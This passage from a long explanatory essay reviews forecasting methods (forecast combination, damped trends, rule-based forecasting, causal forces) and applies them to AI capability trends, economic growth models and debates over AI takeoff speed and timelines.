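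The M4 competition, held in 2018, tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark, an equal average of three standard methods. Simple combinations were still competitive. Wang and colleagues note that an equally weighted one came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth in the main ranking.

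Estimated weights do better when there are enough data to learn them. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 combination methods on 50 datasets containing about 90,000 series. The best linear weighting had errors 2.5% smaller than the median of the individual forecasts for point forecasts, and 5.3% smaller for probabilistic forecasts. These figures slightly overstate the advantage, because Bosch and colleagues picked the best of 18 linear methods after seeing the results. Choosing the single model with the best past record did 2.6% worse than the median on point forecasts. The weights were learned from far more data than anyone has on AI capabilities, so the result doesn't undermine the case for equal weights there.

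Most of these tests cover fairly short horizons, and averaging may help less further ahead. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) tested forecasting methods on 90 yearly series from the first M competition. One year ahead, the equal average had a median error 22% lower than that of a typical single method. Six years ahead, its error was larger than the typical method's. Collopy and Armstrong suggest that errors are more likely to cancel at short range. Another likely reason is that most of the series were growing, but the average included methods that project no trend. These flat forecasts pull the average down, and the shortfall grows every year.

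### Averages that hide a disagreement

Giving exponential forecasts "equal weights" can also mean several things. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours today and doubles every 7 months under one trend and every 3.6 months under the other. After three years, the two forecasts reach about 565 and 16,400 hours. Averaging the hours gives about 8,500, almost all of which comes from the fast forecast. Averaging their logarithms gives about 3,000 hours, and averaging the doubling times gives about 1,800. A forecaster who reports an average therefore has to say which quantity they averaged.

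None of these averages describes what the forecaster believes if one trend is right and the other is wrong. For that, the forecaster can mix the probability distributions by giving each possible outcome the weighted average of the probabilities from the two forecasts. With weights wᵢ, means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², the mixture has mean μ = Σwᵢμᵢ and variance

Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first term is the average uncertainty within the forecasts, and the second comes from the disagreement between them.

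A forecaster can also average quantiles. To do this, they take the date by which each forecast gives a 10% chance of success, average the two dates, and repeat this for every other percentage. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) shows that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a narrower distribution.

The difference can be very large. Going from 16 hours to 1,024 hours takes 42 months on the slow trend and about 22 on the fast one. Suppose each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 months and the forecaster trusts both equally.

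| | Mixture | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32 months | 32 months |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 months | 4 months |
| Chance of arrival within 24 months | 35% | 2% |
| Chance of arrival between 29 and 35 months | 4% | 55% |

The mixture has two peaks, one at 22 months and one at 42, with little probability between them. Averaging quantiles gives a single peak at 32 months, a date that is unlikely under both original forecasts. Someone preparing for the early date would want to know that its probability is about a third. The AI Futures Project's split between superexponential, exponential and slower growth is a mixture of this kind.

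Averaging quantiles makes more sense when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same trend, because the gap between them is mostly error. Wang and colleagues explain that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts can be too wide, because it adds the disagreement between them to the uncertainty the forecasts already include. If the original forecasts are overconfident, the extra width can be an improvement.

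Experts are often overconfident, which is a reason against averaging their forecasts in ways that produce narrow uncertainty ranges. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined data from 49 studies of expert judgement. In 28 of them, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were statistically accurate, compared with the two or three rejections expected by chance alone.

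### Damped trends

Instead of combining a steep trend with a flatter one, a forecaster can project the steep trend and reduce its slope a little each year. Gardner and McKenzie published the standard method in 1985. It keeps a running estimate of the current level, S, and the yearly trend, T. After each new observation, with e the error of the latest one-year forecast, the forecaster updates both:

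Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φTₜ₋₁ + h₁eₜ

Tₜ = φTₜ₋₁ + h₂eₜ

Here h₁ and h₂ set how strongly the level and trend respond to the error. The forecast for m years ahead is

S + T × (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ)

The damping parameter φ usually lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line, and at φ = 0 it is flat. For values in between, growth gradually stops, and the total future increase never exceeds T × φ / (1 − φ).

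The next table applies the method to the logarithm of a time horizon that is 16 hours today and doubling twice a year.

| Years ahead | No damping | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 hours | 56 hours | 49 hours |
| 3 | 1,024 hours | 470 hours | 240 hours |
| 5 | 16,384 hours | 2,650 hours | 670 hours |
| Final level | None | 4.2 million hours | 4,096 hours |

A small change in φ barely affects the forecast after one year but makes a very large difference to its final level. METR's series is therefore too short to show which value of φ is right, just as it is too short to show the ceiling of a logistic curve.

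With longer series, forecasters normally choose the φ that best fits the past data. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing*, did this for 126 yearly series from the first M competition. The median error was 2.6% one year ahead and 14.8% six years ahead, compared with 5.6% and 26.2% for a forecast of no change.

### Rules for recent and long-run trends

Equal weights make no use of what a forecaster knows about a series, such as whether its recent trend is stable. Fred Collopy and J. Scott Armstrong tried to use that knowledge without estimating weights for each series. They drew on published research and on recorded sessions in which five forecasting experts, including Armstrong, explained how they would extend various charts. From these they derived 99 rules for combining four simple forecasts. One forecast is flat, one measures the long-run trend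 by extending a regression line fitted to the whole history, and two measure the recent trend with exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight.

The rules begin by giving the long-run trend 20% of the weight and the two smoothing methods 40% each. Features of the series then move these weights:

- If the last six or more yearly changes all went in the same direction, the recent trend gains 10 percentage points from the long-run trend.
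- If the recent trend is unstable, the flat forecast gains 20 points from the recent trend.
- If the recent and long-run trends point in opposite directions, the flat forecast gains 15 points.
- For long-range forecasts, a stable long-run trend gains 15 points. If the long-run trend has been changing, the flat forecast gains 20 points, mainly at the long-run trend's expense.

The rules produce separate short-range and long-range forecasts and shift gradually from the first to the second over six years.

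A forecaster applying these rules to METR's chart would classify its long-run trend as changing. The long-range forecast would then give no weight to the slow trend since 2019, about a fifth to the flat forecast and the rest to the recent trend. That would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 4.5 months. Collopy and Armstrong tested only yearly data, mostly economic and demographic, and don't know how well the rules work for short series, so this only illustrates how the rules treat a trend that has sped up.

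They developed the rules on 36 series and tested them on 90 others, hiding the last six years of each. The rules' median error was 13% lower than that of equal weights one year ahead and 42% lower six years ahead, where the gap was partly due to equal weights doing badly. The rules helped most when series had clear trends and little noise. On series with two or more signs of instability, they did slightly worse than equal weights.

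Gardner compared the rules with damped trends on the same 90 series. One year ahead, the median errors were about the same, at 3.0% for the rules and 2.8% for damping. Six years ahead, the rules had an error of 11.9% and damping 14.8%. But the ranking at six years varied between groups of series, and Gardner concluded that neither method was consistently more accurate. A single damping parameter can provide much of the benefit of the 99 rules.

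### Causal forces

Some of the rules depend on why a series is moving. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, separate knowledge about forecasting methods from knowledge about the subject. For the second kind, Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, ask the forecaster to judge the combined direction of everything that is pushing on the series. They use five categories:

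- Growth forces push upwards whatever the current trend, as when a company is promoting a product in a healthy market.
- Decay forces push downwards, as with the cost of making a technical product.
- Opposing forces work against the current trend. A company whose stocks of goods are rising will try to reduce them, and one whose stocks are falling will try to rebuild them.
- Regressing forces pull towards an average, as with a baseball player's batting record.
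- Supporting forces push further in whichever direction the series is already moving. House prices may be an example.

The forecaster extends a trend that agrees with the force and damps one that contradicts it. If sales have been falling despite a growth force, the forecaster assumes that the fall will fade. The rules add 5 percentage points of damping for each trend, recent or long-run, that goes against the force, and 10 if the recent trend is unstable. A series with all three problems gets at least 20% damping. At 20%, the forecaster multiplies the long-range trend by 0.8 for a forecast two years ahead and by 0.8⁵, or about a third, for one six years ahead.

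Ordinary extrapolation implicitly assumes a supporting force. Armstrong and Collopy could clearly identify the force on 79 of the series they studied, and none was supporting. Growth forces accounted for 92% of these, so the trend was usually already going in the right direction and extrapolation did no harm.

Adding causal forces to the other rules reduced the median error on 104 series by about 4% one year ahead and 12% six years ahead. All of the benefit came from series where the force was clear. On the 25 series where it was unclear, specifying a force made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

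They also tested a much simpler rule: ignore a trend that contradicts the causal force and forecast no change. On 20 such series, this reduced the median error by 18% one year ahead and 40% six years ahead, compared with extending the trend. The reductions were almost the same on four other collections, covering US Navy personnel, Chinese epidemics, product sales, and economic and demographic data, averaging 17% at short range and 43% at long range.

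That is good evidence that trends going against known forces deserve suspicion. However, about three-quarters of the forecasts in the four collections were for Navy personnel, where Armstrong and Collopy assumed that the force always opposed the trend. They also chose the forces themselves, from general knowledge. Contradictory trends occur in only about 20% of economic forecasts, so the rule would reduce the average six-year error across all economic series by only about 9%.

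### Human judgement against projections

Causal forces let people use their judgement to adjust a forecast in a limited way. Foretell, a platform run by CSET, gave people more freedom. Its users forecast 16 quantities with historical data, and CSET compared their average forecast with an exponential smoothing projection.

To compare quantities with different units, CSET divided each error by the width of the projection's 95% range. For example, the projection for US trade with China in 2020 was $635 billion, with a range $151 billion wide. The crowd expected $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The projection was $75 billion too high, an error of 0.5, and the crowd was $50 billion too low, an error of 0.3. The average of the two would have been $572.5 billion, closer to the actual figure than either forecast.

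Across all 16 quantities, the crowd's mean error was 0.34, against 0.56 for the projection. But the crowd's error was lower by at least 0.1 on only eight quantities. The projection's was lower by that much on three, and the two differed by less than 0.1 on the other five. If the two methods were equally good, the crowd would still do better on at least eight of the 11 quantities with larger differences about 11% of the time, so its lower mean error is encouraging but far from conclusive.

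Some of the questions also overlapped. Two of the crowd's largest misses were about Pentagon spending on AI, which the crowd expected to rise well above the projection but which came in below it. Two others were about facial recognition, where the crowd expected funding and media controversy to stay on trend, but both fell sharply. Each pair may reflect one mistaken belief rather than two independent errors.

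Foretell's users may also have had an unfair advantage, because some questions stayed open during the period being forecast. Where this risk seemed greatest, CSET recalculated the crowd's forecasts from earlier dates and found no important difference. A larger limitation is that the projection used an undamped trend, so the comparison can't show whether the crowd would have beaten a damped trend or an average of several methods.

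Other evidence suggests that using a damped trend for every series is hard to beat. Gardner reports a study by Vokurka and colleagues in which a person looked at each chart and chose a method from a fixed list. The median error over six years was 8.4%, compared with 10.5% for a program that chose automatically and 7.8% for a damped trend on every series.

Judgement seems more useful for deciding what kind of process produced the data. Collopy and Armstrong's forecasts were more accurate when they judged for themselves whether a series grew by constant amounts or constant percentages than when they picked whichever fitted the past data better.

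### When damping fails

Damping assumes that growth will fade, so it forecasts too low when a technology keeps growing exponentially. The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s. A forecaster who started with that growth rate in 1971 and set φ to 0.9 would have predicted a 7.6-fold increase over ten years instead of 32-fold, and about 15-fold over twenty years instead of about 1,000-fold. The forecast could never have exceeded 23-fold, but the number rose more than ten-million-fold over the next fifty years.

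The same forecaster would have been only about 3% too low one year ahead. Someone who updates a damped forecast every year may therefore notice little wrong, even though every long-range forecast is far too low. The warning sign is a run of errors in the same direction, like those in the World Energy Outlook's solar forecasts.

Damping does most harm when a forecaster applies it purely out of caution. If the history is long and growth has been steady, fitting φ to the data will usually give a value near 1, which means almost no damping. Collopy and Armstrong's rules also damp such a trend by less than 1% a year if it agrees with the causal force and a regression line explains 96% of the variation. The ten-year transistor forecast would then be about 26-fold. In hindcasts of technology costs, undamped trends overestimated progress only slightly at long range, so there is little reason to damp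 more heavily.

One of Gardner's series shrank by 10% over the six years before the forecast, then grew by 250%. The damped trend wrongly predicted a further decline, but its error was smaller than a straight line's would have been. A forecaster who recognised a growth force would have damped the decline more heavily, but would still have missed most of the growth.

Causal forces are less useful for conflicts like the one between METR's doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months. Both trends point upwards, so a growth force supports both and can't show which rate is right. Causal forces can help when a trend changes direction. Armstrong and Collopy note that the forces on an epidemic may push it upwards at first, then downwards once immunisation programmes start. Similarly, a forecaster could leave the trend in AI spending undamped for the next few years, then damp it heavily as it approaches the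 limit of what companies can afford.

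## What economic history implies about future growth

Records of economic output go back much further than any measure of AI, but forecasters who extrapolate from them also reach incompatible answers. In the United States, which economists usually take to represent the leading economies, output per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870. Growth in total world output has instead accelerated over thousands of years. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

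The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades, which Davidson calls explosive. Growth of 2% a year would make people about four times as rich in 2100 as they are today, while an economy growing at 30% a year quadruples in under six years.

Davidson gives both trends some weight. The steady trend counts for more in near-term forecasts because its data are newer and better, and the accelerating trend gains weight at longer horizons because its record is longer. The hindcasts of technology costs don't reach 75 years ahead, so this weighting is a matter of judgement.

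### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

The most rigorous extension of the accelerating trend comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s sets how much growth comes from reinvesting it, and δ accounts for depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and without shocks or depreciation, output rises to infinity along a hyperbolic curve.

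Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman's main addition was to let random shocks accumulate, so an early plague or invention affects all later output. His model therefore gives a probability distribution for output at each date.

In Roodman's preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the model implies that output is almost certain to become infinite eventually. Roodman doesn't take this literally, because physical limits would intervene. In one simulation where production uses up natural resources, output soars and then collapses to zero. Roodman concludes that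 the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but Roodman fitted the model to those same observations. He also ran a hindcast, in which actual output was unexpectedly high during the first century of the industrial revolution and unexpectedly low since 1960.

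World output has recently grown much more slowly than the extrapolation implies. Without shocks or depreciation, a curve with B at 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output actually grew an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, doubling over that period. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding the data through 2019 delayed it to 2047.

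The projected date also depends on which quantity is modeled. When the model is fitted to world population alone, the median date at which growth becomes infinite is 2175. When it is fitted to income per person in France, which Roodman used to represent the leading economies, a typical simulation starting in 10,000 BCE becomes infinite by 6600 BCE. The model therefore describes total output much better than it describes income per person in the leading economies, the series behind the steady 2% trend.

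### How much the ancient data can show

Roodman estimated world output back to 10,000 BCE by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person, assuming a subsistence income of $400 a year at the start. World income estimates before 1500 exist only for the years 1 and 1000. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in proportion with population on a logarithmic scale, which accounts for some of the curve's smoothness.

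The population figures are also less independent than they look, because historians have often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. One database lists possible errors of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. When Roodman scaled the whole series up and down in line with these errors, the median date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. In the forecast from 2000, using another economist's income estimates moved the date from 2031 to 2022. These checks suggest that errors in the ancient data affect the date less than the last two decades of slow growth do.

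Ancient data matter more for determining the shape of the growth curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration or the arrival of a new kind of growth. With so few reliable early figures, it is hard to tell whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few steps.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson treats world output since two million BCE as a combination of exponential "modes". Each mode grows at its own constant rate, and the economy speeds up when a faster mode becomes large enough to dominate. Hanson fitted one version of the model that simply sums the modes and another with added parameters that allow transitions to be sharp or gradual.

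| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode from 1730 | 58 years | Not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth by as much as one of the earlier transitions did. These included the transition to hunting from an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains. The version with adjustable transitions, which Hanson prefers, gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives doubling times from about three weeks to four years. Yet the two versions have the same number of parameters and fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%.

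The dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did, a simple calculation puts its end in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

Hanson's preferred version has also predicted too much growth. In that version, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, which implies that output was then doubling every 12 or 13 years. At the actual growth rate from 2000 to 2019, output would double every 19 years.

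One of Hanson's early data points illustrates the problem with ancient data. He took a population estimate of half a million for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE from a 1984 paper. Roodman found that the paper's own numbers, 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than double the roughly four million people alive in 10,000 BCE, so the hunting population would have shrunk instead of doubling steadily.

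### Why acceleration stopped and how AI could restart it

Davidson turned to theories of what causes growth because curve fitting can't show whether recent steady growth is a pause or a lasting change. In one widely used account, ideas raise output, extra output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas.

This loop makes growth accelerate because any number of people can use an idea at once. A country that doubles its factories and workers can roughly double its output using the same designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

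Around 1880, people in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. More output no longer led to more people, so the feedback loop between output and population broke and growth stopped accelerating. If this account is right, Roodman's model overpredicts recent growth because it effectively assumes the loop is still intact.

The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the loop in five regions isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. However, Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

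The same theory gives little support to extending the 2% trend. Ideas have become harder to find, so steady growth has required ever more researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, and without AI, economic growth per person should slow as a result. Davidson is about 75% confident that population growth is the ultimate source of the recent steady growth.

AI could repair the loop if AI systems can replace people both in producing goods and in research. Extra output would then pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas. The AI research loop inside a company depends on algorithms, but this one runs through the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for growth to accelerate:

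β + λ/φ > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when every input that people can build more of rises by 1%. The ratio λ/φ measures the long-run return to research, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 from US data. While people do the work, investment can expand machinery but not the workforce, so β is about 0.3. The two add up to about 0.62, less than the 1 needed for growth to accelerate. If investment can also buy AI workers, β could approach 1 and the sum could approach 1.32. The same equation can therefore explain both steady growth in the past century and explosive growth later.

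The conclusion depends on AI being a close substitute for human workers. Land, energy and other inputs that are hard to expand would also lower β. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Even at 30% growth a year, with no gains in efficiency, energy use would take 26 years to reach that level.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, asked whether official statistics already showed such an acceleration. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines the singularity as the point where economic growth passes 20% a year. The final journal version is Nordhaus (2021).

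The model's growth forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs as relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, computers and software take a growing share of spending as they get cheaper. Because the economy also produces computers and software, growth then accelerates even if the technology improves at a constant rate. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, growth exceeds the plotted range after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows.

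The 2017 draft applied six tests to US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous, elasticity near 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Failed |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Passed, about 100 years away |
| Capital per unit of output is rising ever faster | Failed |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Passed, over 100 years away |
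| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | Failed |

Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The two tests that passed relied on simple extrapolation. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. The share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so at that rate it would get there around 2100. A linear projection is odd for a share that can't exceed 100%, but a logistic curve with the same current slope reaches 80% only about six years later.

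The tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because they assume that computers will go on replacing labour about as easily as they did before. A technology that could do most jobs would change the elasticity of substitution, and data from before it existed couldn't show that change. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias comment on an earlier draft, stressed that growth accelerates in this model without any change in the rate of innovation. The tests therefore provide little evidence about other possible causes of acceleration, such as the feedback loop from output to ideas.

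### Weak links and slow adoption

Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would raise growth quickly, because production consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the hard-to-automate tasks weak links. In the journal version, Jones observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

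Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers on this. Suppose a share f of tasks still needs people, while automated tasks become almost free, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As long as σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table assumes that companies automate 1% of today's tasks each year and leaves out all other sources of growth.

| Share of tasks automated | Years taken | Yearly growth, σ = 1/2 | Yearly growth, σ = 1/3 |
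|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 50% | 50 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 67% | 47% |

Growth stays close to its usual rate for the first 50 years. It becomes explosive only when few weak links remain, because people can then concentrate on the last unautomated tasks. The equation therefore supports both Jones's view that weak links delay the gains and Erdil and Besiroglu's view that the gains could eventually be enormous.

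The last row is probably too high because it assumes unlimited computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the world's hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AI never supplied more than nine times today's input on any task, even full automation would raise output only about tenfold.

Economists and their critics disagree mainly about how fast automation will proceed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated from US data that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers on the same tasks. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that it accounts for around half of past growth. Extending that history implies slow change. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026)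 cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion perhaps becomes detectable after 2100.

Forecast growth is much higher if machines improve faster. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, which assumes "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The post's own forecast is at least 30%, because it assumes automation will come sooner. Even 13% growth would break sharply from the steady trend, doubling output in less than six years.

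Regulation could also slow adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments would struggle to hold back such a valuable technology for decades. They point out that Britain failed to stop smugglers taking industrial machines and skilled workers abroad between the 1780s and the 1840s. Technical difficulty could also spread automation over more years, which would slow growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output works out to 12% a year over 80 years, or 30% a year over 35. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years about the slowest plausible pace, and think each of these obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Still, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

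### Hanson and Yudkowsky on past transitions

Forecasters who expect much faster growth still disagree about how suddenly it would begin. In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson suggested that the transitions to foraging, farming and industry were similar in how sudden they were and how much they sped up growth, so the next one should resemble them. New methods would then spread through trade and imitation, and no single group would leave the rest of the world far behind.

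Yudkowsky thought the arrival of human intelligence was a more relevant precedent. Natural selection had shaped animals slowly for hundreds of millions of years. Then a species with a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's transformed the planet in a tiny fraction of that time. Farmers and factory owners also couldn't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI system could redesign itself and use each improvement to find the next. He therefore expected that one AI project might pull far ahead of the others within weeks or less.

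The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson is a form of the reference class problem. Yudkowsky argued that past rates are a poor guide when the process producing them changes, and that a rough causal argument is then better than a precise extrapolation. Hanson replied that concepts such as "recursive self-improvement" had not proved useful in other cases, so predictions based on them deserved little confidence.

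Both sides had very little data. Hanson was generalising from two or three transitions, with poor data for the earliest. Yudkowsky relied heavily on one, and nobody has a scale for measuring the size of that jump in ability.

### Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, challenged the comparison with human evolution in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection didn't select for the ability to build a civilisation, so easy improvements to that ability could go unused for a long time. AI developers compete to build useful systems, so before anyone builds one that transforms the economy, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable.

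Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, while doubling in one year means 100%. A hyperbolic curve like Roodman's would pass, because after a four-year doubling, its next doublings would take about 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 years. A jump from 3% growth to a one-year doubling would fail.

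A transition between Hanson's growth modes could also be sudden by Christiano's definition, even if it is spread across many companies and countries, as Hanson expects. If world output is the simple sum of the old economy and a new sector, a new sector that doubles every two weeks would grow from 1% of the old economy's size to match it in about 13 weeks. World output would then double within a year without first having doubled over four years.

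In their 2021 debate on the question, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about which curve should stay smooth. Christiano expected smooth growth in things that many people pay for and work to improve, such as the economic value of AI. Yudkowsky thought that smooth progress on measures such as perplexity was little help in predicting when a dangerous new ability would appear. He also doubted that economic output would give much warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough not to need permission.

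If Yudkowsky is right about adoption, output could fail Christiano's test even while AI abilities improve smoothly. Weak links would have a similar effect, since they hold back output until most tasks are automated. The test is therefore a better measure of how much economic warning people will get than of how smoothly the technology improves.

The two did find one prediction on which they differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, someone who began at even odds between their views should now favour his by about two to one. That is a modest shift, and the result is more direct evidence about the speed of AI progress in mathematics than about a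 jump in world output.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 historical trends, most of them technological. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once. Ten jumps clearly exceeded a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge, which had a far longer span than any earlier bridge.

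This shows that large jumps happen, but it doesn't give a reliable base rate. The researchers were looking for jumps, and they examined many of the trends because someone suspected one there. A random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer. They also had to choose what to measure. The telegraph cable was a huge jump in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic, but not over land.

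Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them easier to find in slow trends. If bridge spans are growing 1% a year, a bridge 2.7 times as long as the previous record is a century ahead of the trend. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a jump of even ten years would require a ten-billion-fold increase. AI could therefore advance alarmingly fast without ever producing a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts counted. World output grows much more slowly, at about 3% a year, so a doubling in one year would equal about 23 years of progress. None of the ten events caused anything close to that.

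## How the choice of rule changes AI forecasts

Anyone can work out how much the choice of rule changes an AI forecast by keeping the data fixed and changing only the rule. Neither economic history nor hindcasts of technology costs show which AI trend to trust.

### Six rules for the same data

Suppose again that the best time horizon is 16 hours in December 2026 and has to double six times to reach 1,024 hours. Every row of the table uses METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, its recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or both.

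| Rule | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 42 | June 2030 |
| Average of the two dates | 32 | August 2029 |
| Recent rate, halving after a year | 31 | July 2029 |
| Average of the two growth rates | 28.5 | April 2029 |
| Recent rate | 22 | Autumn 2028 |
| Recent rate, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 17 | Spring 2028 |

Averaging the dates gives a later forecast than averaging the growth rates. Averaging the dates is equivalent to making three of the six doublings at each rate, which takes 21 months at the slow rate and 10.8 at the fast one. Averaging the growth rates is equivalent to spending 14.3 months at each rate, during which the horizon doubles about twice at the slow rate and four times at the fast one. The target arrives sooner because more of the doublings happen at the fast rate. With these two rates, the wait forecast by averaging the dates is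 always 11% longer, however many doublings the target requires.

The three compromises in the middle of the table give dates within four months of one another, so for someone using both trends, how they blend them makes little difference to this forecast. Choosing between the two trends matters far more, because their dates are 20 months apart.

In this example, measurement error matters less than the choice between the recent and long-run rates. Six doublings would take 20 months at the low end of METR's February 2026 range for the doubling time since 2023, and 29 months at the high end. That nine-month spread is about half the gap between the forecasts from the two rates.

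### How the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on its model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times and published its reasons each time, so readers can see whether new data or new rules changed them. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools.

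The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* model had, mainly because it used a different method to model how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. The group said its views had changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence.

The assumption about whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, which sets the shape of the curve, has an even larger effect. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa pointed out that this parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine its value.

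His alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons altogether. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly capability turns into automation. People do the remaining tasks, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks automated. That factor is 2 when half the tasks are automated and 100 when 99% are.

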